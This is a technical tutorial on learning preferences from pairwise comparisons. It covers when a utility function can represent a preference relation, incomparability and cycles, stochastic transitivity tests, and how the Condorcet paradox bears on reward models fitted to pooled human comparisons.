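# Learning Utility Functions and Learning Preference Relations from Comparisons

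## What utility functions and preference relations are

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that predicts people's preferences from examples of their earlier ones, mostly comparisons. For example, a search engine user clicks the third result and skips the first two, or a judge reads two answers from a language model and marks the better one. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) places the subject at the intersection of economics, decision theory, statistics and machine learning. Preference learning has inherited two ways of describing a preference from the older disciplines. A utility function gives every option a number, which is higher for options a person likes better. A preference relation is a set of statements about pairs of options, each of the form "x is at least as good as y". Anyone learning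 preferences from comparisons has to decide which of the two to fit.

A tenant's choice among three flats illustrates the difference. Flat A costs €900 a month, has 40 square metres and is 20 minutes from her work. Flat B costs €1,000, has 60 square metres and is 35 minutes away. Flat C costs €1,200, has 50 square metres and is 10 minutes away. No flat is better than another on all three counts, because A is the cheapest, B the largest and C the closest.

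### Preference relations

The notation x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". A preference relation on the flats is any set of such statements. It may leave some pairs uncompared, and the statements may form a cycle.

For two flats A and B, if the relation contains A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the tenant strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If it contains B ≽ A but not A ≽ B, she strictly prefers B. If it contains both, she is indifferent between the flats, written A ~ B. If it contains neither, the flats are incomparable for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also starts with "at least as good as" and derives strict preference and indifference from it.

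Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, because in both cases the tenant has no strict preference. Benavoli and Azzimonti start from strict preference and count two options as indifferent whenever neither is preferred to the other, so their definition treats incomparable options as indifferent. The two cases remain distinct if indifference requires two positive statements, that each option is at least as good as the other. An indifferent tenant has weighed two flats and found them equally good. A tenant who cannot compare them may not have visited C yet, and a visit would settle the matter. Or she may have no way to weigh a longer commute against a bigger living room, and then further visits will not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example of this last kind, a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant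 panda.

A relation is *complete* if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. It is *antisymmetric* if x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold only when x and y are the same option, which excludes ties between different flats.

The tenant's preference relation can easily be complete but not transitive. Suppose she compares two flats at a time and takes whichever is better on two of the three counts. A beats B on rent and commute, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and commute. Her preferences then form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

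Mathematicians and economists have names for the better-behaved relations, and three of them recur throughout preference learning.

| Name | What it requires | Example with the flats | Number possible on three flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Complete and transitive; ties allowed | A ~ B, both ≻ C | 13 |
| Linear order (total order, ranking) | A weak order that is also antisymmetric, so without ties | A ≻ B ≻ C | 6 |
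| Partial order | Strict preference is transitive and has no cycles; some pairs may stay unranked | A ≻ B, with C incomparable to both | 19 |

The partial order in the last row also shows that an unranked pair is different from a tie. If C were tied with both A and B, transitivity would make A and B tied as well, but the tenant prefers A to B.

The counts give a feel for how much each requirement cuts away. Take it for granted that every flat is at least as good as itself. Each of the three pairs can then be in any of four states (a strict preference either way, indifference, incomparability), which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 relations. Completeness removes incomparability and leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Of these, 14 fail transitivity and 13 are weak orders. (The 19 partial orders are patterns of strict preference only, so they do not slot neatly into this sequence.)

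### Utility functions

A utility function u assigns a real number to each option. It represents a preference relation when x ≽ y holds if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). For example, u(A) = 3, u(B) = 2 and u(C) = 1 represent the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, and the numbers 2, 2 and 1 represent the weak order in which A and B tie above C. The condition must hold in both directions, so the numbers can't imply a preference that the relation lacks. If the tenant prefers A to B but cannot compare C with either, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 match her one preference but don't represent her preference relation, because they also put B above C.

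For a finite set of options, a preference relation has a utility function exactly when it is a weak order. Given a weak order over flats, each flat's utility can be the number of flats, itself included, that it is at least as good as. Conversely, any relation with a utility function is a weak order, because any two real numbers are comparable and their order is transitive. Infinite sets need further conditions, which the economist Gérard Debreu studied in 1954. For example, suppose a tenant always takes the lower rent and looks at size only when two rents are exactly equal. The tenant's preferences form a weak order, but no utility function represents them if rent and size can vary continuously.

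A ranking always has more than one utility function. For example, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent A ≻ B ≻ C, and so do 9, 4, 1 and 100, 2, 1. If g is any strictly increasing function, then g(u(x)) > g(u(y)) exactly when u(x) > u(y), so u and g(u) represent the same relation, and no number of plain comparisons can distinguish them. Utility of this kind is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of the numbers carries information, not the size of the gaps between them. The values 100, 2, 1 therefore don't imply that the tenant likes A fifty times as much as B.

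*Cardinal* utility makes the size of differences meaningful, as with temperature, where the step from 27 to 29 degrees is as large as the step from 41 to 43. Choices between flats aren't enough to measure it, so the usual method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses lotteries. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then offer the tenant either flat B for certain or a lottery that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7, since the expected utility of the lottery is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. The step from C to B is therefore larger than the step from B to A, though the zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary.

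Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, so social scientists should keep to ordinal comparisons. Some statistical models can infer differences in utility from comparisons, but only by making an extra assumption. For example, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the log-odds of A winning against B equal u(A) − u(B).

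### Learning from comparisons

A learning program receives only a list of pairs, each with a stated winner, and has no access to the tenant's relation or her utilities. *Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 2011; first published in 1999) treats such feedback as a set of pairs (u, v), each an assertion that u should rank above v, and allows the assertions to contradict one another.

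Cohen and colleagues favor comparisons because people supply them more readily than labels or scores. If someone opens the third email in a list first, one can reasonably infer that it belonged above the others, but not that it is urgent or how urgent it is. They also see an advantage in reading existing ratings as comparisons, because a 7 from one film-goer may not mean the same as a 7 from another.

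The lists leave out some pairs. Among r options there are r(r − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three flats and 4,950 for a hundred. In an example by Benavoli and Azzimonti, an imaginary Alice considers 16 room temperatures, from 10 to 25 °C, and compares 19 of the 120 possible pairs. She prefers 19 degrees to 15, and 15 to 23, so by transitivity she must prefer 19 to 23. Following every such chain through her answers settles only six more pairs and leaves 95 open. Her answers do not include 17 or 18 degrees at all. To predict the other 95 pairs, a program has to assume something about how preference depends on temperature, for example that neighbouring temperatures have similar utilities.

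The comparisons also contain errors. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, design their method for incomplete and sometimes contradictory data, since errors of observation alone can produce conflicting preferences. The tenant may misread a rent, or answer differently on Monday and Tuesday when two flats are close. A cycle in the data therefore doesn't prove that her preferences are cyclic. A questionnaire that asks only which flat is better can also distort the data, because it records ties and incomparable pairs as wins for one flat. A pair may also be missing from the data because nobody asked her about it, rather than because she finds the two flats incomparable.

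There are two ways to learn from such a list, which Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning*, trace to the two descriptions of preference. A *utility model* scores each option separately. Training adjusts the scores so that, as far as possible, the winner of each recorded pair has the higher one, and the model predicts that the higher-scoring option will win a new comparison. A *relation model* takes two options together and predicts the winner, which makes the task ordinary classification with two possible answers. Cohen and colleagues use a relation model that returns a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 is a strong recommendation to rank the first option above the second, a value near 0 is a strong recommendation for the reverse, and a value around ½ means no recommendation.

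Every utility model yields a relation model, since its scores can be compared, but not every relation model can be converted into a utility model. A relation model might put A over B with a value of 0.8, B over C with 0.7 and C over A with 0.6, and no three scores reproduce those predictions. *An efficient reduction of ranking to classification* (2007) treats this as a crucial difference between the two settings, because a scoring function puts the options in a linear order and a learned preference function in general does not. According to the encyclopedia entry *Learning from preferences*, pairwise learning is the more general approach because it can also yield partial orders, but it makes a full ranking harder to obtain.

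### Ranking objects and ranking labels

Learning problems also differ in what the program knows about the options. In *object ranking*, each option comes with features. For example, a program receives the rent, size and commute of each flat, learns one tenant's taste from her comparisons, and can then rank a new flat D. In *label ranking*, the options are only names, and the features describe the person. A program receives the age, income and household size of many tenants, together with some of their comparisons among the same three flats. It can then predict how a new tenant would order A, B and C, but it cannot rank flat D. *Learning from preferences* describes object ranking as ordering "varying sets of objects under invariant preferences", and label ranking as ordering a fixed set under varying preferences.

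Both problems have utility models and relation models. For objects, a utility model is one function of a flat's features, and a relation model is one function of the features of two flats. For labels, a utility model needs a separate function for each flat, say f_A, f_B and f_C, which takes the tenant's features and returns the utility of that flat to her. The relation model of Hüllermeier and colleagues instead uses a separate classifier for each pair of labels, so it needs three for the three flats and m(m − 1)/2 for m labels. The two problems overlap, since one can treat a person and a label together as a single object and score the combination with one function, as Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier note.

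A utility function assumes more than a preference relation, because it makes every two options comparable and rules out cycles. People often say it is harder to learn for this reason. Hüllermeier and colleagues agree that learning each pairwise preference separately will typically be easier, but their reason is that it is difficult to get consistent scores from people.

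## What a utility function assumes that a preference relation does not

Anyone who fits a utility function to a tenant's comparisons of flats assumes in advance that the tenant's preferences form a weak order, meaning that they are transitive and cover every pair of flats. The function gives each flat a real number. Any two real numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so the function ranks every pair of flats, possibly as tied, and the rankings never form a cycle. This holds whether the function is a weighted sum of rent and size, a neural network with one output, or a list of scores that the tenant made up.

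The converse also holds on a finite set, where every weak order has a utility function. One such function is the count used earlier, where u(x) is the number of options, including x, that x is at least as good as. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≽ y fails, then y ≽ x by completeness, so y's count includes every option in x's count. It also includes y, which x's count does not, so u(y) > u(x). Hence x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

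The formula fails without either assumption. In the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, each flat is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2 and the cycle becomes a three-way tie. If the tenant prefers A to B but cannot compare C with either, A scores 2 and B and C score 1 each. These scores rank A above C and B equal to C, although she has made neither judgment.

Benavoli and Azzimonti state the same theorem in terms of strict preference. On a finite set, ≻ has a utility function if and only if it is asymmetric (x ≻ y excludes y ≻ x) and negatively transitive (if x ≻ y, then any third option z is worse than x or better than y). They do not list completeness as a condition, but asymmetry guarantees it. They define x ≽ y as "not y ≻ x", so ≽ is complete exactly when ≻ is asymmetric. Asymmetry is hard to object to, and the demanding assumption is now negative transitivity. A tenant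 who prefers flat A to flat B but cannot compare flat C with either violates it, because she ranks C neither below A nor above B.

### Infinite sets

The counting formula fails when an option is at least as good as infinitely many others. If the options are countable, meaning that we can list them as a first, a second, a third and so on, we can fix the formula by giving the nth option the weight 1/2ⁿ and defining u(x) as the total weight of the options that x is at least as good as. This total never exceeds 1, and the earlier proof still works.

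For uncountable sets, the converse can fail. The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order on the plane, which compares points the way a dictionary compares two-letter words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* define it for bundles of two goods, with (a₁, a₂) ≻ (b₁, b₂) if a₁ > b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂. No amount of the second good makes up for any loss of the first. The order is complete and transitive, and it has no ties between different points.

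Suppose the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers had a utility function u. For every real number r, the point (r, 1) is better than (r, 0), so the gap between u(r, 0) and u(r, 1) contains a rational number. If s is larger than r, then (s, 0) is better than (r, 1), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. The gaps never overlap, so each real number gets a different rational number. That is impossible, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many rationals.

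The same problem can arise with only one good. Suppose the numbers from −1 to 1 are ranked by absolute value, with ties broken in favour of the positive number. Each r above zero then ranks just above −r, and the same argument rules out a utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complains that finance textbooks get this wrong. For example, Fama and Miller assert that comparability and transitivity are enough for a utility function when the alternatives are points in n-dimensional space, which Varma points out is false even for a single good.

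*Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) restates Debreu's theorem as saying that a utility function exists if every pair is comparable and the preference order is continuous. On the plane, continuity means that if every option in a convergent sequence is at least as good as y, then so is the limit, and if y is at least as good as every option in the sequence, then y is at least as good as the limit. The lexicographic order is not continuous. The points (1, 0), (½, 0), (⅓, 0), … are all better than (0, 1), but they converge to (0, 0), which is worse than (0, 1).

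Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. A tenant who cares only whether the commute is under 30 minutes has discontinuous preferences, but a utility of 1 for commutes under 30 minutes and 0 for all others represents them. A weak order has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set of options that contains, for every pair x ≻ y, some z with x ≽ z ≽ y. In the lexicographic order, only points with first coordinate r lie between (r, 1) and (r, 0), so the set would need a different point for every real number r and would be uncountable.

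None of this matters much for someone with a list of comparisons. The tenant who always takes the lower rent and looks at size only to break ties has a utility function if rents come in whole cents and sizes in whole square metres below 1,000. Her utility can be the size minus 1,000 times the rent in cents, so that one cent of rent outweighs any difference in size. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's remark that a complete and transitive relation can lack a utility function even on a finite set is a slip, as the counting formula shows.) In practice, completeness and transitivity are the assumptions that matter.

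### How many relations each requirement removes

Three flats are few enough to list everything that a utility function excludes. If we consider only strict preferences, then in each of the three pairs the first flat is better, the second is better, or neither is. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 asymmetric relations. This matches the number of complete relations counted earlier, but "neither" now covers both ties and incomparable pairs.

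| Requirement added | Relations left | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference is asymmetric | 27 | Preferring x to y and y to x at once |
| Strict preference is transitive (partial order) | 19 | 2 cycles, and 6 chains with a missing link, such as A ≻ B and B ≻ C with A and C unranked |
| Unranked pairs behave like ties (weak order) | 13 | 6 relations that rank one pair and leave the third flat unranked against both, such as A ≻ B with C apart |
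| No unranked pairs (linear order) | 6 | 7 relations with at least one tie |

The third row excludes relations whose unranked pairs cannot all be ties. The remaining 13 relations are compatible with a utility function, but that doesn't mean the tenant has one. For example, she might prefer both A and B to C without ranking A against B. Equal scores for A and B would fit that pattern, but she may be unable to compare them.

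If every pair must have a winner, only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 relations are possible for three flats. Six are linear orders and the other two are cycles, one in each direction, so transitivity removes a quarter of the relations. That share rises quickly with the number of options. Only 24 of the 64 relations for four flats are linear orders, and only 120 of the 1,024 for five. The number of possible relations also grows when pairs need not have a winner. For four flats, there are 219 partial orders and 75 weak orders.

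### Incomparability and cycles

A utility function therefore rules out both incomplete preferences and cycles, and a tenant can have either one without the other. Suppose she counts a flat as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on rent, size and commute. Her preferences are transitive, but they don't rank any pair among A, B and C, because each flat is the best of the three on at least one of these. The two-out-of-three rule ranks every pair but produces a cycle.

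The arguments for the two assumptions differ in strength. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey and illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. She enters a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has A again but 30 cents less, and the dealer can start over. The argument also assumes that the stamps can be combined with money, and that each preferred swap is always worth some payment to her whatever she has already paid, since the dealer can't keep taking her money if she stops paying after the first round.

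The case that rationality requires completeness is weaker. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who must choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers the first to all the others. She can choose without ranking the other four. Likewise, if a cheap, large and central flat comes on the market, the tenant doesn't need to know how she would have chosen between B and C.

### The small-improvement argument

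One could still defend completeness by arguing that apparent incomparability is really indifference. If the tenant prefers neither A nor B, perhaps they are equally good for her, and a utility function can assign them equal numbers. This claim is easy to test.

Let A+ be flat A with its rent lowered from €900 to €890. The tenant prefers A+ to A because it is cheaper. If A and B were equally good, then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B would give A+ ≽ B by transitivity. B ≽ A+ could not also hold, because together with A ≽ B it would give A ≽ A+. She would therefore have to prefer A+ to B. But she may not, because B has 20 more square metres and a commute that is 15 minutes longer, and €10 does little to settle how she should weigh the space against the commute. If she still prefers neither flat, then A and B are incomparable for her, not equally good.

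If two options are tied, any real improvement to one should make it preferred, whereas incomparable options can remain incomparable after many small improvements. A+, A and B form one of the six patterns in the table's third row, in which two options are ranked and the third is incomparable to both.

The argument relies on transitivity, which critics dispute. The encyclopedia gives an example with 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who likes coffee without sugar is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, even though she can compare any two cups. One can model her preferences with a utility function u and a threshold δ, so that she prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) > δ.

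The tenant might be like the coffee drinker. If δ = 1 and the utilities of A, B and A+ are 0, 0.5 and 1.2, she prefers A+ to A, because the difference of 1.2 is greater than δ, but has no preference between B and either of them, because those differences, 0.5 and 0.7, are smaller than δ. So the small-improvement argument rules out an exact tie, but we can't tell from her three answers whether she is unable to compare the flats or fails to notice small differences in value.

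A second improvement can rule out a fixed threshold. Suppose the rent falls again, to €880, and she prefers the flat at €880 to the flat at €890, and the flat at €890 to the flat at €900. Each of these two differences exceeds δ, so the cheapest and most expensive versions are more than 2δ apart, and B cannot lie within δ of both. If she still can't rank B against any of the three versions, no single threshold explains her answers. The encyclopedia states the general condition that, with a fixed threshold, whenever x ≻ y ≻ z, any fourth option must be worse than x or better than z.

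Incomparable options can also create a money pump. A tenant who holds A+ might swap it for B because she doesn't prefer A+, and later swap B for A for the same reason. She would then have the same flat at a higher rent. Her situation is better than the stamp collector's because she doesn't prefer what she gets in either swap. She can avoid the loss by refusing any flat that is worse than one she has already given up.

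### Utilities that work in one direction

An incomplete preference can have a utility function in a weaker sense, where x ≻ y implies u(x) > u(y) but a higher number need not imply a preference. Such a function always exists for a finite partial order. For example, u(x) can be the number of options that x is strictly better than. If x ≻ y, then x is better than y and than everything that y is better than, so u(x) > u(y).

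Preferences that contain a cycle do not have even a one-way utility. A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. On a finite set, a one-way utility exists exactly when strict preference has no cycles. A utility function fitted to cyclic preferences must therefore contradict at least one of the tenant's preferences. If her preferences have no cycles but leave some options incomparable, the function can agree with all of them, but it adds others that she does not have.

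The added comparisons are arbitrary. If the tenant prefers A to B and cannot compare C with either, a one-way utility can put C first, last, in between, or level with A or with B. All five versions are consistent with what she said, but they differ on whether she would take C over A. Aryal writes that reducing such preferences to one function either loses information or forces an arbitrary aggregation. One remedy is to keep a set of utility functions and accept only the comparisons that hold under all of them.

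Aryal also says that any incomplete preference has at least one utility function of the one-way kind, citing Edward Szpilrajn's theorem that every partial order extends to a linear order. The claim is true for finite and countable sets but not in general, because a linear order need not have a utility function. The lexicographic order on the plane is already linear, and the proof that it has no utility function used only the one-way requirement.

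Stuart Armstrong's *Toy model piece #1* (2019) shows how the extra comparisons come about in practice. Armstrong wanted to turn partial preferences, such as "the more people smile, the better", into utility functions over all possible worlds. He later replaced the method, but its behaviour is instructive. If the preferences form separate chains, with no comparisons between one chain and another, each chain gets evenly spaced utilities centred on zero. A chain of four worlds gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. (Where there are cycles, Armstrong merges the worlds in each cycle into one and gives them all the same utility.)

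The best world in the longer chain now has a utility of 3 and the best in the shorter chain has 2, although nobody compared them. A reader pointed out in the comments that this ranking is fragile. Suppose we add two near-copies of the shorter chain's worst world, each differing by the position of a single atom and each very slightly worse. The chain now has five members with utilities −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Adding two bad worlds has raised the utility of its best world from 2 to 4, which is higher than that of the best world in the other chain.

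Armstrong replied that all the preferences in one chain should have equal weight. The tiny preferences among the copies would then belong to a separate partial preference with a very low weight, and the original order would not change. The reader answered that this seems to postpone the work until someone combines the partial preferences. Another reader objected that a chain of good worlds and a chain of terrible ones get the same average utility. Armstrong answered by adding a preference that ranks extreme poverty below having all one's needs met. That is surely right, but it means asking for the missing comparison instead of deriving it from the ones already given.

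### What a relation model really drops

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier draw the consequence for machine learning in *Learning from preferences*. Scoring, they write, "implicitly assumes an underlying total order relation", since numerical scores make all alternatives comparable, whereas learning from pairs also allows partial orders. (Strictly speaking, scores presuppose a weak order, because two options can have the same score.)

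The claim is true of preference relations but needs a qualification for relation models. In the method with one classifier per pair of labels, the classifier for A and B returns 1 if the tenant prefers A and 0 if she prefers B. Whatever the data, the three classifiers together produce one of the eight relations that rank every pair, so they cannot return a partial order with an unranked pair. Six of the eight are linear orders, which a utility function could also produce, and the other two are cycles. Such a model therefore still assumes completeness, as a utility function does, and drops only the assumption of transitivity.

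A classifier that returns a probability doesn't by itself identify incomparable pairs. A value of 0.52 for flat A over flat B might mean that the tenant slightly prefers A, that she is nearly indifferent, that she cannot compare the two, or that the training data contained few similar pairs. Identifying incomparable pairs requires a rule for when the model should abstain, or data in which people could decline to choose. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier list predicting incomparability and indifference as a direction for future research.

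The same holds for one of the approaches in Benavoli and Azzimonti's survey of Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Some researchers use them to learn a function of two options, constructed so that swapping the options reverses the sign of its value. This guarantees asymmetry but not transitivity, so cycles are possible. Incomparability is again impossible, because on Benavoli and Azzimonti's definitions an asymmetric strict preference corresponds to a complete weak one. Of the relation models described so far, the one by Cohen and colleagues comes closest to dropping both transitivity and completeness, because it reserves the value ½ for pairs on which it makes no recommendation.

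### Meanings of "linear"

Linearity is a stronger assumption than completeness. Every two options in a linear order are comparable, so a linear order is always complete, but a cyclic relation that ranks every pair is complete without being linear. The two assumptions are easily confused, partly because "complete" has two uses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's table of orders, "complete ordering" is another name for a linear ordering, whereas a complete relation is merely one that leaves no pair uncompared.

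Economists also call a utility function u "linear" if u(pX + (1 − p)Z) = p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Z), where pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The corresponding assumption about preferences is the *independence axiom*, which says that X is at least as good as Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p above zero. The idea is that mixing the same chance of Z into both options should not change how they compare.

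Neither independence nor completeness implies the other. Suppose a tenant has two utility functions, one that ranks A above B and one that ranks B above A. She considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on both functions. Her preferences satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same Z multiplies the difference in their expected utilities by p on each function and never changes its sign. They are not complete, because the two functions disagree about A and B and she therefore cannot compare them.

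Economists have studied incomplete preferences for decades. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that doesn't require every two alternatives to be comparable. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) proved that if the prizes form a compact metric space, as a finite set of flats does, possibly incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms can be represented by a set of utility functions. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) examines when the same is true for more general kinds of mixtures, again assuming independence but not completeness.

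A tenant who judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome has complete and transitive preferences that violate independence. She ranks the flats A ≻ B ≻ C, but she is indifferent between a 50–50 lottery over A and C and a 50–50 lottery over B and C, because the worst outcome of both is C. She has a utility function over lotteries, which is the utility of the worst flat each one might give her, but it isn't linear in the probabilities.

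Measuring cardinal utility with lotteries requires both assumptions. The method is to find the one probability of A at which the tenant is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. If her preferences are incomplete, there may be no such probability. She might take the gamble when the chance of A is above 0.8, refuse it below 0.5, and be unable to compare the two options in between, in which case the utility of B is not a single number.

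In statistics and machine learning, a linear utility is usually a weighted sum of an option's features, such as rent, size and commute. This assumes much more than completeness and transitivity. A flat exactly halfway between A and B on all three features would have a rent of €950, a size of 50 square metres and a commute of 27.5 minutes. A weighted sum must give it the average of the utilities of A and B, so the tenant can't prefer it to both. Many people do like a compromise, and a curved utility function can represent that preference without violating completeness or transitivity.

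## Testing whether the comparisons contain cycles

A utility function rules out incomparable options and cycles, but a list in which every comparison has a winner can only provide evidence about cycles. If a tenant has compared every pair of flats once, we can look for cycles by checking each set of three flats. Longer cycles need no separate check because they always imply a cycle of three. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves this for majority preferences without ties. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle. When some pairs are missing, a cycle of four may not contain a complete set of three, so we have to check for longer cycles too.

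The number of cycles is hard to interpret. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, on average. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with options numbered from 0 to 101. One person prefers the higher number in every pair, except that she prefers 0 to 2. Another person's only exception is that she prefers 0 to 101. Both are one answer away from a ranking, yet the first person has one cycle and the second has 100, because every number from 1 to 100 forms a cycle with 0 and 101.

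### Noise and choice probabilities

A tenant can also produce a cycle by chance. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model describes her exactly, and she chooses A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.6. Odds multiply under this model, so her odds of choosing A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of about 0.69. If she answers each of the three questions once, her answers form a cycle 22% of the time. The cycle A over B over C over A has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 ≈ 0.11, and the opposite cycle has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.11. The two directions are equally likely under every Bradley-Terry model, so clearly more cycles in one direction than the other is evidence against the model.

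We need repeated answers to tell accidental cycles from cycles in her underlying tendencies. Let P(x, y) be the probability that she chooses x over y. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) counts x as at least as good as y when P(x, y) is at least ½. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires this relation to be transitive. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of odour choices in roundworms, sets out two stricter versions. All three conditions apply when P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½.

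| Requirement | Condition on P(A, C) | If P(A, B) = 0.7 and P(B, C) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least ½ | At least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of P(A, B) and P(B, C) | At least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C) | At least 0.7 |
| Bradley-Terry model | The odds multiply | About 0.78 exactly |

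Weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when some utility function assigns higher utility to the more frequent winner of every pair and equal utility to options that split 50–50. Strong stochastic transitivity holds in any model where P(x, y) is an increasing function of u(x) − u(y). If A is above B and B is above C, the utility gap between A and C is at least as large as each of the other two gaps, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model is more restrictive, because any two of these probabilities determine the third.

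### The cycle-sum test

This last property gives a test that needs no fitting. Let W(x, y) = ln(P(x, y)/P(y, x)) be the log-odds that x beats y. Under a Bradley-Terry model, W(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so around a loop of three flats

W(A, B) + W(B, C) + W(C, A) = (u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every set of three, we can pick any option r as a reference and define u(x) as W(x, r). The loop through x, y and r then gives W(x, y) = W(x, r) − W(y, r) = u(x) − u(y), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

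Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call this quantity the cycle sum. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each log-odds is ln 2, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 instead of zero.

The best Bradley-Terry model for this cycle scores all three flats equally. If we rotate any set of scores, so that B gets A's score, C gets B's and A gets C's, the new scores fit equally well because the cycle is symmetric. The log loss (the average negative log of the probability that a model gave to the actual winner) is convex in the scores, so the average of all three rotations fits at least as well, and that average gives every flat the same score.

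Equal scores give a predicted probability of ½ for every pair and a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the unit of log loss when logarithms are natural. The true probabilities have a loss of ⅔ ln(3/2) + ⅓ ln 3 ≈ 0.637 nats, so the utility model's loss is about 0.057 nats higher per comparison. The model has learned nothing from data in which one flat in every pair wins twice as often as the other, although the difference in loss may look small.

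With real data, we can only estimate the probabilities. If the tenant chose A over B in 20 of 30 trials, B over C in 20 of 30 and C over A in 20 of 30, the cycle sum is 2.08 with a standard error of about 0.67, which puts it 3.1 standard errors from zero. With ten answers per pair in the same proportions, it would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero, and we could not rule out chance. If one option wins every trial in a pair, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so the data need some smoothing first. If we test many loops, we should also expect a few large sums by chance.

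The cycle sum can be non-zero even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.9 and A beats C with only 0.7. The cycle sum is 3.5, larger than for the 2/3 cycle, but ranking them by utilities 3, 2 and 1 correctly predicts the more frequent winner of every pair. These probabilities satisfy weak but not strong stochastic transitivity. So it is enough to check weak stochastic transitivity if we only need to predict winners, but we need the cycle sum if we want Bradley-Terry probabilities.

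We can also measure how much of a table of log-odds a utility function could explain. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem from game theory that any such table splits in exactly one way into differences of utilities and a purely cyclic remainder. With finitely many options, an option's utility is its average log-odds against all options, including itself. In the example with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, A, B and C get utilities of about 1.01, 0 and −1.01, and the remainder adds 1.18 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. For the 2/3 cycle, the utilities are all zero, so the remainder is the whole table.

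### Cycles from pooling people

The 2/3 cycle can arise even when no individual has cyclic preferences. Suppose one tenant ranks the flats A ≻ B ≻ C, a second ranks them B ≻ C ≻ A, and a third ranks them C ≻ A ≻ B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Their pooled comparisons therefore have no utility function, even though each tenant has one. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 1780s in his work on voting.

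The paradox matters for reward models, the utility models that developers use to train language models, because developers usually fit them to the pooled comparisons of many people. Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures the pooled preferences if the response that a majority prefers always gets the higher score. Such scores are a one-way utility for the majority preferences, so they exist exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. This condition doesn't otherwise restrict how scores relate to probabilities, so it is weaker than what a Bradley-Terry model requires.

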